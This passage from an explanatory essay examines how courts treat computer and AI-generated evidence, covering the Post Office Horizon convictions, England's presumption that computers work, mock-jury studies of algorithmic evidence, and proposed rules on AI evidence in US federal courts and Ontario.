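In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. The Post Office held subpostmasters, who ran the branches, responsible for money that Horizon showed as missing. Sometimes no money was missing, and faults in the software had created the apparent shortfall. According to Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015.

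One of them was Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey. Her lawyers argued that Horizon might be at fault and repeatedly asked for more data about it. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. In 2019, after hundreds of subpostmasters sued, a High Court judge found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that its original version was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

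Even if Horizon had been much more accurate, it could have led to many wrongful convictions. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 subpostmasters are stealing, and that Horizon shows a shortfall in each of their branches and a false one in 1 per cent of the others. It is correct for 99 per cent of branches, but only 50 of the roughly 150 shortfalls come from theft. If the Post Office prosecuted everyone with a shortfall, about two-thirds of the defendants would be innocent.

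The subpostmasters' complaints were evidence against Horizon, because many people who did not know each other reported the same sort of problem. But helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having trouble, and each court saw only one defendant, whose excuse seemed weak.

The case shows how an organization that controls both a machine and its records can make the machine almost impossible to contradict. It is not evidence of how readily jurors believe computers, because many subpostmasters never faced a jury. They pleaded guilty, often to false accounting in the hope of avoiding a theft charge.

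An earlier system, Capture, is now causing similar disputes. Lord Beamish, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, said in a March 2026 speech that the first Capture case was going to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing it (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The woman whose conviction is at issue has died, and her elderly husband is still waiting. Capture ran on separate computers rather than a network, and Beamish blames corrupted floppy disks and errors in the program. He said there were fewer than 30 such cases.

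### The presumption that computers work

English law made Horizon harder to challenge. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the courts then applied a common law presumption that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it was not. Parliament had repealed the equivalent rule for civil cases in 1995, but according to Mayer Brown, no presumption replaced it.

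Green (2023) points out in *Computer says guilty* that courts could not function without presumptions. They presume, for example, that a contract is not a forgery unless someone shows otherwise. Presuming that computers are reliable avoids hearings on software that would add nothing to most disputes about a phone bill or a cash machine receipt. Mason explains in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that a defendant should in principle need little evidence to rebut this presumption, and that the party relying on the computer must then prove that it was reliable.

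Evidence of a fault is usually in the system's own records. A defendant needs those records to raise a doubt, but a court may not order anyone to hand them over until the defendant has raised one. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on the use of algorithms in criminal justice, argues that the subpostmasters' inability to rebut the presumption is reason enough to shift the burden of proof to whoever relies on the software.

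The government asked for views in January 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill in February 2026 that would have removed the presumption and restored section 69. The law reform charity JUSTICE supported the aim in its briefing on the *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) and cited AI and deepfakes as further reasons for change.

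By March, peers expected ministers to change court procedure instead. Baroness Kidron called this a "quick fix" and asked how people without access to a system could show that it had gone wrong. Another speaker, summarizing a letter from the minister, said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India requires authentication through a strict statutory process. The speaker added that the three countries' criminal courts "have not ground to a halt", according to Parallel Parliament.

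The presumption still appears to be in force in late 2026. The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026, most of which took effect on 5 October, mainly cover other subjects, such as domestic abuse and reporting restrictions.

A right to see Horizon's error logs and other branches' complaints would probably have helped the subpostmasters more than bringing back section 69, which might not have saved them. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing the section, partly because it did little to reveal errors. Someone responsible for the computer could simply certify that it was working, and the Post Office had plenty of people willing to say that about Horizon.

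### What mock jurors make of algorithms

Researchers can't easily experiment on real juries, so they ask members of the public to read a case and decide it. *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (Rogers and Vanderplas, 2023) reports a study in which 569 people in the United States read testimony about an attempted robbery. The only evidence against the defendant was a comparison between a bullet from the scene and a gun from his car. Depending on the version, a firearms examiner testified that the bullet and gun matched, that they didn't, or that the comparison was inconclusive. In the testimony given to 259 of the participants, the examiner also reported the result of a bullet-matching algorithm, and a second expert explained how the algorithm worked.

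Nearly everyone found the witnesses credible. Of the 569 participants, 535 gave the examiner one of the top two ratings, and 250 of 259 gave the algorithm expert one of the top two. The algorithm had almost no room to raise ratings this high, so Rogers and Vanderplas couldn't tell whether it made the evidence more convincing. They suggest that a later experiment include tougher cross-examination and information about error rates, to lower the ratings enough for a difference to show.

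Participants paid attention to the examiner's conclusion. When the examiner reported a match, 62 per cent voted to convict, compared with 7 per cent when the result was inconclusive and 5 per cent when the bullets didn't match. Participants didn't seem to mistake the algorithm's score, a number between 0 and 1, for the probability of guilt. But they felt they understood the algorithm less well than the examiner's own comparison, even though they rated the expert who explained it as highly credible.

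The algorithm in the experiment always agreed with the examiner, so the experiment did not test disagreement between a machine and a person, which is what mattered in Horizon. The credibility ratings were also for two human experts, not for the machine.

In an earlier study cited by Rogers and Vanderplas, Brandon Garrett and colleagues told people that the similarity between two fingerprints was some number of times more likely if they came from the same person than if they came from different people. The number ranged from 10 to 100,000, but it did not significantly change how likely people thought it was that the prints were the defendant's. If the odds were 1 to 1,000 beforehand, 10 should raise the probability to about 1 per cent, and 100,000 should raise it to about 99 per cent. Jurors who treat these alike are either convicting on weak evidence or ignoring strong evidence.

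Learning that an expert used AI may make jurors more sceptical. In Hooper's *Hypothetical Courtroom* (2026), a student project at the University of Lynchburg in Virginia, participants read about the trial of a defendant with psychopathic traits. Their confidence in the expert witness fell significantly once they learned that the expert had used AI. They may have distrusted AI, or taken the mention of it as a hint that something was wrong. The study can't show whether the drop in confidence improved their judgements, because that depends on how good the AI was, and the case was invented.

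Neither experiment used a talking robot, so Beale and Lawrence's prediction that jurors would trust a humanlike machine too much is still untested in a mock trial.

### New rules for AI evidence

In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule covers an expert who uses AI, but it does not clearly cover an officer who ran a face recognition program, knows nothing about how it works, and tells the jury the result. In August 2025, the judges and lawyers who advise on the federal evidence rules published a proposed Rule 707 to fill this gap. The proposed rule would have applied the same standards to machine-generated evidence that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it.

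The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to the committee's *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). In testimony included in the committee's *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026), Thomas Allman called it premature. The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, feared that it would encourage unreliable evidence (*WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI*, 2026). A Florida lawyer's *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026) objected that AI outputs are not testimony and express no human opinion, so a rule for expert witnesses was the wrong model. Roth's answer to those who say that machines don't think would apply here too, because the jury needs protection from an unreliable result whether or not the result is an opinion.

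The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided in May not to put the rule forward. It redrafted the rule for further study, narrowing its focus from "machine-generated" evidence to artificial intelligence. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, which partly answers the Washington Legal Foundation. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The new version would also require advance notice to the other side. In its notes, the committee adds that judges should consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

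The redraft defines artificial intelligence as a system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions". That would include face recognition but probably not an accounting program that adds up a branch's takings, so a rule written for AI could fail to cover a future case like Horizon.

Any such rule may be a long way off. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it was more than three years away at the earliest, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Groups including the American Civil Liberties Union say parties are already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

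In October 2026, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposed a simpler solution, which Solum (2026) summarizes in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. No evidence rule clearly stops an officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If a neighbour had said it, the officer's testimony would be hearsay. But the hearsay rule covers only statements by people, so it would not clearly cover the Philadelphia tip either. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that courts would exclude them unless an exception applied.

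The federal committee had already doubted that hearsay law could help, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the hearsay rule already deals with dead witnesses, who can't be cross-examined, by excluding most of what they said.

The exceptions are a bigger problem because many of them rely on assumptions about human psychology. Courts may admit a remark that someone blurted out in shock, on the theory that the speaker had no time to invent it. They may also admit an absent witness's self-incriminating statement, because people seldom say such things about themselves unless they are true. Neither theory applies to a language model, which can invent a story instantly and has no reputation or freedom to lose by confessing. Courts might also have admitted Horizon's figures under the exception for business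 records, since the Post Office kept them routinely. Roth had rejected a hearsay-style ban for machines in 2017, partly because the existing exceptions rest more on tradition than on evidence. She also noted that courts turned to machines because human witnesses are fallible.

Ontario is taking another approach, for civil cases only. Its courts have already dealt with invented citations, and the province's Civil Rules Committee, which Lauwers chairs, has drafted rules on AI evidence. If a party acknowledges that AI produced its evidence, the judge could require the party to identify the system, the training data and the prompts, and to show that the output is reliable. If the court finds that a party has presented AI-generated material, such as a faked video, without saying so, it would presume the material inadmissible. Wilbur reported on 3 November that the committee had sent a heavily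 amended version to the province's attorney general and expected to have revised text that month. A Toronto lawyers' group had questioned whether the province needed the rules.

The disclosure requirements may be hard to meet. A party that used a commercial chatbot usually can't find out what data the developer trained it on. Prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy, so the rules would not force anyone to disclose them. But a judge could refuse to admit the output if the party withheld the prompts.

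Even when a party discloses its prompt, the result can mislead if the party made several attempts and kept the best one. Suppose a chatbot gives the answer a lawyer wants only 20 per cent of the time. If the lawyer asks ten times in separate conversations, the lawyer has an 89 per cent chance of getting that answer at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The judge would then see a neutral question and a favourable answer, both genuine. The judge would need to see all ten conversations, or let the other side ask the question again, to discover that the chatbot usually gives a different answer.
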